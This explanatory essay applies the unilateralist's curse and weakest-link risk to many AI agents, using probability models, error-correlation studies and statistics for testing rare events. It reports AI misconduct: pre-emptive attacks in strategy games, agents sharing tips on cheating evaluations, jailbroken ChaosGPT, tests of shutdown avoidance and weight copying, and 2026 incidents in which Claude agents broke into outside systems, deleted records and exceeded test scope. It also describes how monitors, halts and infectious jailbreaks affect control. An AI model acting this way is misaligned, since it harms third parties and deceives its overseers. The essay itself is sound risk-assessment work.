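# The unilateralist's curse and weakest-link risk among many powerful AI agents

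## When one agent can decide for all

The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own fallible judgment of whether the step will do good. Even if all of them mean well, the agent with the most optimistic estimate acts, so harmful steps happen more often than if the group decided together. Weakest-link risk is the broader problem that a group's least careful member can set the level of safety for everyone in it. Philosophers and economists developed both ideas with people, companies and states in mind, and the same reasoning applies to populations of AI agents.

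Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, take one of their examples from Australian history. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had 24 sent from England for hunting, and reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Within three years they numbered in the thousands, and their descendants spread at about 100 km a year. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, confirmed this account with genetic evidence. Of 62 rabbits from the mainland, 57 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across the continent. They put the cost to agriculture at about $200 million a year.

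They also note that settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, and that for seventy years none of those introductions spread far. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, whereas Austin's consignment included wild ones. An observer in 1858 could have pointed to decades of harmless releases as proof that one more would do no damage. But the outcome depended on the single worst release, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier ones.

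In the other case, which is hypothetical, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°. That nation is decisive, meaning that its choice changes the outcome, because no other nation would act.

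### Terms and origin

An agent here is anything that can choose and act, whether a person, a company, a state or an AI system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent more narrowly, as a large language model with surrounding software that lets it plan, act and observe the outcome in a repeated loop. It counts each running instance as a separate agent, even when many instances share one design. A population is all the agents under assessment, such as every AI agent with access to a given network. Only some members may count for a given action, because the rest lack the access or skill to take it.

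A drastic step is an action that greatly affects everyone and is hard or impossible to undo. In a unilateral situation, each of several agents can take or block such a step, whatever the others want. The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful steps that results when well-meaning agents in such a situation each act on their own judgment.

The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set out the argument in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, which cites a 2012 technical report from the institute that already used the term in its title. The finished article by Bostrom and colleagues, published in *Social Epistemology* in January 2016, also proposed a remedy called the principle of conformity. Under this principle, agents in a unilateral situation should reduce how often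 they act alone by enough to cancel the curse.

### Error, recklessness and fear

An agent can take a harmful, drastic step because it is honestly mistaken, reckless, or afraid that someone else will act first. The cause matters because better information may correct an honest mistake but have no effect on recklessness.

The curse in its strict sense concerns only honest error. Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who all want the common good and whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. No individual is biased towards action, but the group is, because it acts whenever the highest estimate favours acting, even if the average does not. One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published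 it, believing that the good of breaking nuclear secrecy would outweigh the harm of helping would-be nuclear states. Whether they were wrong is still open to argument. Austin's rabbits fit the strict definition less well, since he wanted game to shoot as well as to benefit the colony.

A reckless agent acts because it gives little weight to harm to others or accepts high risk, not because it misjudged the facts. Malice is the extreme case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone built a month after GPT-4's release by bypassing the model's safety filters. Its instructions were to "destroy humanity" and establish global dominance, and it compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to gain influence. A more accurate forecast of the consequences would not have stopped the builder.

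Fear can also drive a careful agent to do what it would otherwise avoid. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side comes to fear what the other side fears, and asked whether this could happen even between two rational players. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a milder historical example. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so his case involves both fear and error.

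AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a repeated game in which each agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The agents received only a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another attacks. An attack ended 65% of games with two agents and 81.3% of games with three.

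A third player adds another chance of attack, so attacks would become somewhat more frequent even if no agent changed its behaviour. The results for Anthropic's Sonnet suggest that this doesn't explain the whole rise, because it never attacked in 20 two-agent games, yet 30% of its three-agent games ended in an attack. Across all the models, the share of written reasoning that cited precaution or pre-emption rose from 27.9% to 34.4%. "Fear" is only a convenient word for this pattern, since the models wrote their reasoning under instructions and it may not show what drove their choices. The game also rewards surprise attacks in themselves, so the figures don't separate attacks made out of fear from those made for advantage.

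*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several artificial general intelligence systems would lose nothing by seizing power, the only stable outcome involves some conflict. The paper's formal results cover a single system facing a single human authority, and the conjecture about several systems remains unproved.

### Two descriptions of one structure

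The economist Jack Hirshleifer supplied the vocabulary for the weakest-link side of the subject in 1983. He studied how well people provide a shared good under different rules for combining their efforts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the same rules to computer security and explains them with the walls of a city:

- Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of what everyone does. One wall protects the city, and every builder's work adds to its strength.
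- Under the weakest-link rule, safety depends on the smallest effort. The wall varies in height, and attackers come over at the lowest point.
- Under the best-shot rule, safety depends on the largest effort. The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

"Any one agent can act" sounds like a best-shot rule, and "the least careful agent sets the safety of the whole" is a weakest-link rule. They describe the same structure. Let a be 1 for an agent that takes the drastic step and 0 for an agent that refrains. The step happens if the largest a in the group is 1. Now describe the same agents by their restraint, r = 1 − a. Then

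min(r₁, …, r_N) = 1 − max(a₁, …, a_N).

The group's restraint equals that of its least restrained member. In the aerosol case, nineteen nations have r = 1 and one has r = 0. The group's restraint is therefore 0, and that one nation releases the aerosols even though the average restraint is 0.95.

Varian also shows how group size affects reliability when effort is harder for some agents than for others. In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on the agent who finds effort hardest. A larger group is more likely to include an agent who finds it very hard, so reliability falls as the group grows, while in a total-effort system it rises. If all the agents are identical, however, adding more of them changes nothing in the weakest-link case. The danger in a large group therefore comes from differences among its members. Under the unilateralist's curse, the members differ in their judgments,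 so even agents with identical aims and equal care can disagree enough for one of them to act.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that succeed only if every member gets the right answer. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, individual agents were right between 35.6% and 50.0% of the time at every team size. Teams of two succeeded in 15.6% of episodes, and teams of eight or more never did. Larger teams did worse mainly because more agents had to be right. Each team size was tested in 45 episodes, so a success rate well under 1% would usually show up as zero.

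The team experiment already has the form of the reversed case, in which any one agent can block something that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if all things, alive and dead, weep for him. All do except one giantess, so he is not released. Similarly, one signatory can hold up a treaty that all must ratify, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, and others may reflect an honest view that the resolution would do harm. This reverses the original problem, because the agent with the most pessimistic estimate decides and the group does too little. A rule that every agent must consent to a drastic step would therefore stop rash action, but it would also let any agent veto useful action, including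 action to contain a danger.

### A test with four questions

Four questions show whether a given action creates this kind of risk, and how serious it is.

1. Can one agent do it alone? If not, the situation is not unilateral.
2. Can others stop it in time? Interception is the detection and stopping of a drastic step before it does its full damage.
3. Can anyone undo it?
4. Does everyone bear the result? If the harm falls only on the agent that acts, that agent has good reason to be careful.

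The worst combination of answers is yes, no, no, yes. The table applies the questions to five actions an AI agent might take. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Action | One agent alone? | Others stop it in time? | Anyone undo it? | Everyone bears the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a software flaw | Yes, if it knows the flaw | Only before publication | Not the disclosure, though a patch limits the harm | All who rely on the software |
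| Releasing model weights | Yes, if it has access to them | Only before others copy them | No | Potentially, through misuse by any recipient |
| Deleting shared data | Yes, if it has permission | Seldom, because deletion is fast | Yes, if separate backups exist | All who use the data |
| Striking a rival first | Yes | Depends on warning and defences | Rarely | The rival, and bystanders if the conflict spreads |
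| Leaving an agreement | Usually | Sometimes, during a notice period | Often, by rejoining | Only if the agreement fails without that member |

Releasing a model's weights comes closest to the worst combination. It can also let more agents take further drastic steps. Bostrom and colleagues see a similar pair of risks in gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. A single person can release the organism or publish the instructions for making it.

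The chance that someone publishes a flaw depends heavily on how many agents know of it, much as a secret is more likely to come out when more journalists have it. Deleting data is the mildest case if backups exist, but even reversible steps cause problems. Someone has to repair the damage, more of it may accumulate before anyone notices, and agents who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. Leaving an agreement is drastic only under a weakest-link rule, where one departure is enough to make the agreement fail. A pact to withhold a dangerous technology fails if one capable member leaves, but a fund with fifty contributors survives the loss of one.

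The second question is the hardest to answer in advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that secretly prepares a contagious virus and then releases it. Human societies would need months or years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, even with help from friendly systems as capable as the attacker. Having a majority of well-behaved agents does not guarantee that an attack will be stopped if attacking is much faster than repairing the damage.

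### The opposing claim, and why AI makes the question pressing

The rival view is that fragmentation, the division of total capability among many agents with no large share for any of them, is safer than having a few powerful agents. Its defenders argue that it limits the damage one agent can do before others stop it, because a small agent faces many others that can detect, resist and repair what it does. They add that the majority can copy any method a minority uses to gain influence, which is known as the strategy-stealing argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the dangers but lists greater decentralisation and increased robustness among the possible benefits of having many agents. In Hirshleifer's terms, the defenders are claiming that defence follows a total-effort or best-shot rule, so more defenders make everyone safer. This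 can be true even if restraint follows a weakest-link rule. In that case, fragmentation lowers the total risk only if the reduction in damage from each harmful step outweighs the greater chance that some agent takes one.

AI makes this a practical question because software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. There are also several developers. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project observed at the start of the year that a few companies were competing for the lead, and explored a scenario in which two rivals trail the front-runner by only a month. Unlike twenty nations, copies also share a design, and Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw in it can recur in every instance, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake at once.

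A failure can spread through a group of AI agents faster than a person can intervene, and threats of dismissal or liability do little to deter an agent whose identity lasts only as long as its task. More people and organisations are also letting agents act on their behalf. Companies usually put such decisions through risk and compliance departments, but a consumer can approve an autonomous agent alone, and Reid and colleagues judge the technical barrier to be low. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capability of autonomous agents among the past year's key developments in AI risk.

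Deployment was still uneven in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design, and they kept customer-facing agents under tight limits. But a unilateral situation can arise without connected agents, whenever several agents working separately have access to the same system or the same dangerous information.

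## Calculating the chance that some agent acts by mistake

The chance that at least one well-meaning agent takes a harmful step depends on how often a single agent misjudges the step and on how many agents could take it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this with a short probability model that assumes equally error-prone agents, independent errors and a single decision, though each assumption can be relaxed.

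### The basic model

Let V* be the true net value of a drastic step for everyone, so the step is harmful overall if V* is below zero. No agent knows V*. Each agent's estimate is V* + d, where d is a random error, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or less.

1. An agent wrongly favours a harmful step if its error is larger than −V*. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V*).
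2. One agent refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N.
3. At least one agent therefore acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of errors then lie between −1 and 1, so V* = −1 means the step's harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. The table gives the chance that at least one agent takes the step.

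| Agents able to act | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.135% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74.1% |

At V* = −1, each agent judges correctly 84% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents takes the harmful step is about 50%. If the step is more harmful, it takes more agents to reach 50%, because fewer errors are large enough to make the step look worthwhile. When p is small, the number needed is about 0.7/p, which is about 30 agents at V* = −2 and about 510 at V* = −3. While N × p is well below 1, the group's chance is close to N × p, so a group of ten is nearly ten times as likely as a single agent to take the step.

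Bostrom and colleagues prove in their working paper that the group's chance of acting by mistake approaches 100% as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case no agent makes a big enough mistake, and the chance stays at zero for any N. The risk in a large population therefore depends on how common extreme errors are, which is also the hardest thing to learn from a limited test. For example, Laplace errors with the same standard deviation as normal errors are more often extreme, so p at V* = −3 is 0.72% instead of 0.135%, and the chance for a group of 100 agents is 51% instead of 13%.

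The errors may also be biased in one direction. If agents overrate a step by half a unit on average, p at V* = −1 rises to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five agents acts rises to 84%. If they underrate it by a full unit on average, p at V* = −1 falls to what it would otherwise be at V* = −2, and the chance for five agents is only 11%. This caution lowers the chance for a group of any given size, but the chance still grows with the number of agents and reaches 90% with 100.

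All these figures assume the step is harmful. If it is beneficial, extra agents help, because the group misses the benefit only if every agent misjudges it. At V* = +1, a single agent wrongly refrains 16% of the time, while five agents all refrain about once in 10,000 cases. Whether a larger group does better overall therefore depends on how many of the available steps are harmful and how harmful they are.

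### Why the highest estimate decides

A group in a unilateral situation acts if its highest estimate is above zero. Adding agents raises the highest estimate, while the average stays near V*. With standard normal errors, the largest error averages 1.16 among five agents, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. So for a step with V* = −3, the highest of 1,000 estimates will on average be slightly above zero.

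Auction theorists know this pattern as the winner's curse. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and the overpayment grows with the number of bidders. The arithmetic is the same in both problems, but a bidder wants the item for itself and bears the loss from its own mistake, while an agent in a unilateral situation is trying to serve everyone, and its mistake harms everyone.

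Evidence that a population of AI agents votes accurately is not evidence that it is safe when any member can act alone. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument that large groups judge well, but jury theorems, as Dietrich and Spiekermann define them in *Jury Theorems*, concern how likely a majority is to choose correctly between two alternatives. Suppose five agents each independently misjudge a harmful step 16% of the time. A majority gets it wrong in 3% of cases, but at least one agent gets it wrong in 58%. With nine agents, the majority's error rate falls to 0.7%, while the chance of at least one error rises to 79%.

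Both results depend on agents making errors independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, while the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable does not. Similarly, in the unilateralist's curse, adding an agent can never lower the chance that someone acts, provided the others behave as before, but error is nearly certain in very large groups only if enough of the agents' errors are independent.

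### Agents that differ

If agent i errs with probability p_i, and errors are still independent, the chance that at least one agent acts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

The chance that at least one agent acts by mistake is never lower than the largest p_i, so care by the others cannot make up for one very poor judge. If 99 agents each err 0.1% of the time and one errs half the time, the chance that at least one errs is 55%. Making the 99 perfect would lower this only to 50%, but reducing the poor judge's error rate to 0.1% would lower it to under 10%.

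These hundred agents err 0.6% of the time on average. If they all erred at exactly that rate, the chance that at least one acts by mistake would be 45%. For any given average, differences between agents raise this chance, so an assessor who calculates it from the average error rate will understate the risk. An assessor who tests only a sample of the agents may miss the worst one.

Poor judgment matters most for the most harmful steps. Suppose one agent's errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. At V* = −1 it errs 31% of the time, about twice as often as the others. At V* = −3 it errs 6.7% of the time, which adds about as much risk as fifty ordinary agents.

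### Copies and shared evidence

The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic one for AI agents. Identical copies that see the same evidence and reason in the same way arrive at the same estimate, so the chance that at least one of a thousand copies acts is the same as the chance that a single copy does, 16% at V* = −1. The errors of actual copies fall between identical and fully independent, because language models generate text partly at random and copies may work from different information.

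To calculate the cases in between, split each agent's error into a part that all agents share and a private part:

d = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (private part).

Both parts are normal with standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Only the private parts give a larger group more chances to err. At V* = −1, the chance that at least one agent acts is approximately:

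| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 49% | 30% | 16% |
| 30 | 99% | 63% | 36% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 51% | 16% |

The two middle columns are close to what researchers have measured. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between three models from different developers, counting each answer as either right or wrong. Using models from several developers therefore makes errors less correlated,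 but still far from independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič convert a correlation into an effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models count as about 1.65. These numbers measure how much averaging improves accuracy, so they don't belong in the formula for the unilateralist's curse. With 1.1 agents that formula gives 17%, whereas the table gives 36% for thirty agents at a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cancels the private errors, but when any agent can act alone, the largest private error can decide the outcome. Thirty copies may therefore barely improve a joint estimate and still double the chance that someone acts.

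A hiring experiment comes close to a direct test of the independence formula. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 99.7% of applicants (1 − 0.75^20) would get an interview from at least one of the 20 firms. In the simulation, only about 80% did. Some of the firms' agreement was correct, because some applicants really were a poor fit. But Kim and colleagues also compared models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

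Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found the same link between accuracy and shared errors in newer models. The models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a card game, and inferred which of two hint conventions each player was using. Where there was evidence for the convention, a single reading by Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11.5% of the time, and three readings were all wrong 9% of the time. So at least one of the three was wrong in between 13% and 17% of cases. Independent errors would have made this 31%. When one Opus 5.5 reading was wrong, the other three samples were wrong too in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for the less accurate GPT-5.4-mini.

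None of these tasks required a model to judge whether to take a drastic step, so the correlations are only a guide to how such judgments would correlate. Observed rates of harmful actions are better evidence where they exist.

Shared evidence can link the errors of agents even if their designs differ. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that a jury's votes all depend on one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, even excellent jurors make the same mistake. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested the AI equivalent by having language-model agents write reports on the same document. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated them as independent became badly overconfident, and the share of its uncertainty ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. The agents' reading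 errors had a correlation of about 0.72. An assessor therefore needs to know what each agent reads as well as which model it runs on.

Shared errors make it less likely that any agent acts by mistake, but more likely that agents are wrong together. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one judgment is wrong in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. If the errors are fully shared, both figures are 20%. A population of copies is thus less likely to contain any mistaken agents, but if one copy is mistaken, the copies that should have stopped it probably are too.

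### Repeated chances

If each agent faces k separate decisions of the same kind instead of one, with independent errors, the exponent becomes N × k. Ten agents that each face 100 such decisions at V* = −3 have the same 74% chance of at least one mistaken action as 1,000 agents that each face one. Asking an agent about the same decision again raises the chance less, because much of its error will carry over from the first answer.

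Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies this arithmetic to technology that could end civilization. Suppose N actors hold such a technology, and each has the same small probability q of using it in any year. (Sotos writes E and P for these quantities.) Civilization survives y years with probability

(1 − q)^(N × y),

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(N × q) years. A million actors with a yearly chance of one in a billion each give a median of about 700 years. A thousand actors with a yearly chance of one in a thousand each give about eight months.

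The risk may be more than anyone would accept well before the median time. If each of 10,000 actors has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the chance that civilization ends within ten years is 1%. Sotos argues that numbers like these could become realistic, because nearly 180,000 people each wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years drops to under 200. Sotos adds that machine intelligences would count as actors if they had the technology.

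The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured q, and doubling it halves the survival times. Sotos's q also covers every reason for acting, including hatred and mental illness as well as error, so the results are not estimates of the unilateralist's curse alone. An actor who acquires the technology in order to use it has a q of 1, and the other actors' restraint then makes no difference. Sotos also holds N and q constant, assumes that the technology always works, and ignores near misses, which might frighten people into taking better precautions.

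### When a caught attempt stops the rest

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes this reaction to failure in the calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a developer that runs many AI systems, the paper calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a "naive model", partly because the developer may see a failed attempt and respond. In the paper's simplest example, the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear and competent attempt, until a new safety case is approved. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before monitors catch one.

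Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, monitors catch it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or monitors catch one, the chance that success comes first is

s / (s + c).

The total risk is this figure multiplied by the chance that any attempt occurs. For example, 1,000 systems might each have a 1% chance of making one attempt, with a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds and a 90% chance that monitors catch it. Each system then has a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the simple formula gives 39% for the whole population. With a halt after the first caught attempt, the risk is about 5%, and adding more systems hardly raises it.

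The size of the correction depends on what share of attempts monitors catch. If they caught only 5% in the same example, the risk would be about 32%, only slightly lower than with no halt. The shortcut s / (s + c) would overestimate this risk at 50%, because with only about ten attempts there is a fair chance that none succeeds or is caught. For a halt to work, the developer must also recognise what the monitors have caught and stop the other systems. If several developers or countries run similar systems, a halt by one leaves the others' systems running.

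Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent, because a system whose attempt fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work and do better next time. They suggest allowing for this by giving systems a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

Simultaneous attempts are a more serious problem, because they leave no time to react. Clymer and colleagues describe many AI systems launching cyberattacks at once, so that at least one can copy its weights out of the developer's control. The systems wouldn't need to plan this together. One cause that Clymer and colleagues discuss is an "infectious jailbreak", an input that makes a model misbehave and pass the same input on to other models. A flaw that all copies share could have a similar effect if the same event triggered it in every copy. An assessor should therefore not count on the first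 failure among near-identical agents to give warning of the others.

### What the model leaves out

Agents in the basic model take no account of one another. A more sophisticated agent would realise that its choice matters only if every other agent has refrained, and that their restraint is a reason to doubt its own estimate. It would therefore require a higher estimate before acting, by an amount that depends on N. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents would often start from different beliefs, have overlapping information and be unsure how many others could act, which makes the right adjustment harder to find. Thinking about the others can also make an agent more willing to act, if it expects a rival to strike first.

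The model also gives only the probability of a harmful step, and neither limits the damage nor adds it up across agents. It assumes that the step happens only once and that its value, V*, is the same whichever agent acts, so ten mistaken agents do no more harm than one. This fits a leaked secret, which nobody can leak twice, but it fits attacks on separate targets poorly, because their harm grows with the number of attackers and the most damage each attacker can do before others stop it may be small. Dividing power among more agents could therefore raise N while reducing the harm from each mistake. But a smaller harm is also easier to mistake for a benefit, unless the agents' errors in estimating the step's value shrink too.

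## Measuring how often AI agents take drastic steps

To use these formulas, an assessor needs a value for p, the chance that one agent takes a harmful step on one occasion. Evidence for p comes from test runs and records of use. Testers know how many runs they did, but usually do too few to see a rare action. Records of use cover far more tasks, but companies often publish the number of incidents without the number of tasks, so outsiders cannot work out a rate.

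### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose testers run an agent n times and never see the action. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

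Ten thousand runs without a drastic step are therefore still consistent with a rate as high as 0.03%, or 300 drastic steps in a million deployed tasks. This is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected events in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
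| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

If the true rate is at the upper bound, the next n tasks have a 95% chance of containing at least one event, so an agent could pass 10,000 test runs and still be very likely to take the step in its next 10,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a whole deployment has less than a 5% chance of any event, testers would need nearly sixty times as many clean runs as there will be deployed tasks. No developer can test for a catastrophic action on that scale when the system is widely used.

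The bound also assumes that testers notice every event. If they would notice only half, it doubles to 6/n.

The runs may also not be independent. Ten thousand runs may consist of 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times, which samples the model's randomness well but covers only 100 situations. If 2% of situations reliably trigger the action, a test with 100 situations has a 13% chance of including none of them, however often the testers repeat each one. Agents can also influence one another during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a wiki site into a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. Counting runs that exchange information as separate trials overstates the evidence from the test.

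### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour in one response. A model might refuse a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and give dangerous instructions once. Testers who ran the query once would almost always count it as safe, but it would cause harm across millions of uses.

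The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

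The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The theory allows three shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4 and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 reaches 10^−3. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when rarity increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. The forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries is therefore that the most dangerous one will elicit the behavior about 2% of the time, although no test query did so more than about 0.1% of the time.

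The earlier formula for agents that differ also gives the chance that at least one deployed query produces the behaviour, if queries replace agents. The most dangerous queries often contribute most of the risk, but Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

Their main experiment measured whether Claude models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would elicit the information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off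 by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Typical queries are therefore a poor guide to the worst ones and tend to make a model look safer than it is.

A second experiment is closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The most important cases are those in which no prompt in the test sample made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful option. In these cases, the forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The advantage was much clearer in forecasting how many prompts would lead the model to choose that option,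 where the error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

Because the forecasts use only ten of the sampled queries, they depend heavily on which queries were sampled. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, while commercial models answer billions of queries. They also assumed that deployment queries would be of the same kind as the test queries, but this fails when users adapt to the model or put it to new uses. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also may not match what it does when it has tools.

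Long tasks are also harder to test repeatedly. In September 2026, Anthropic described runs that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Sampling a short answer a hundred times takes little time, but doing a hundred such runs for each of a thousand starting situations would take over a million hours of agent time.

### Incidents on real systems in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unapproved actions on real websites and computer systems. The cases occurred during training, testing and companies' internal use.

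| Event | When it happened | Found or disclosed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models attacked outside systems in seven test runs | One run in January, the rest by July | Disclosed 30 July and 9 September | Unauthorised access, copied data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of 9 out of 43 AISI test runs | By early August | Disclosed 4 August | Effects on real people and organisations |
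| OpenAI agents used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data | Summer | Disclosed 25 September | Agencies reported no exposure of private data |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | Found 28 September | None known, as the tip went to spam |
| A Claude model filed 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Reported in October | None known, as officials had processed none |

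The seven runs in the first row caused the most serious damage. They came from four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

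Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, so it didn't find the January incident until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

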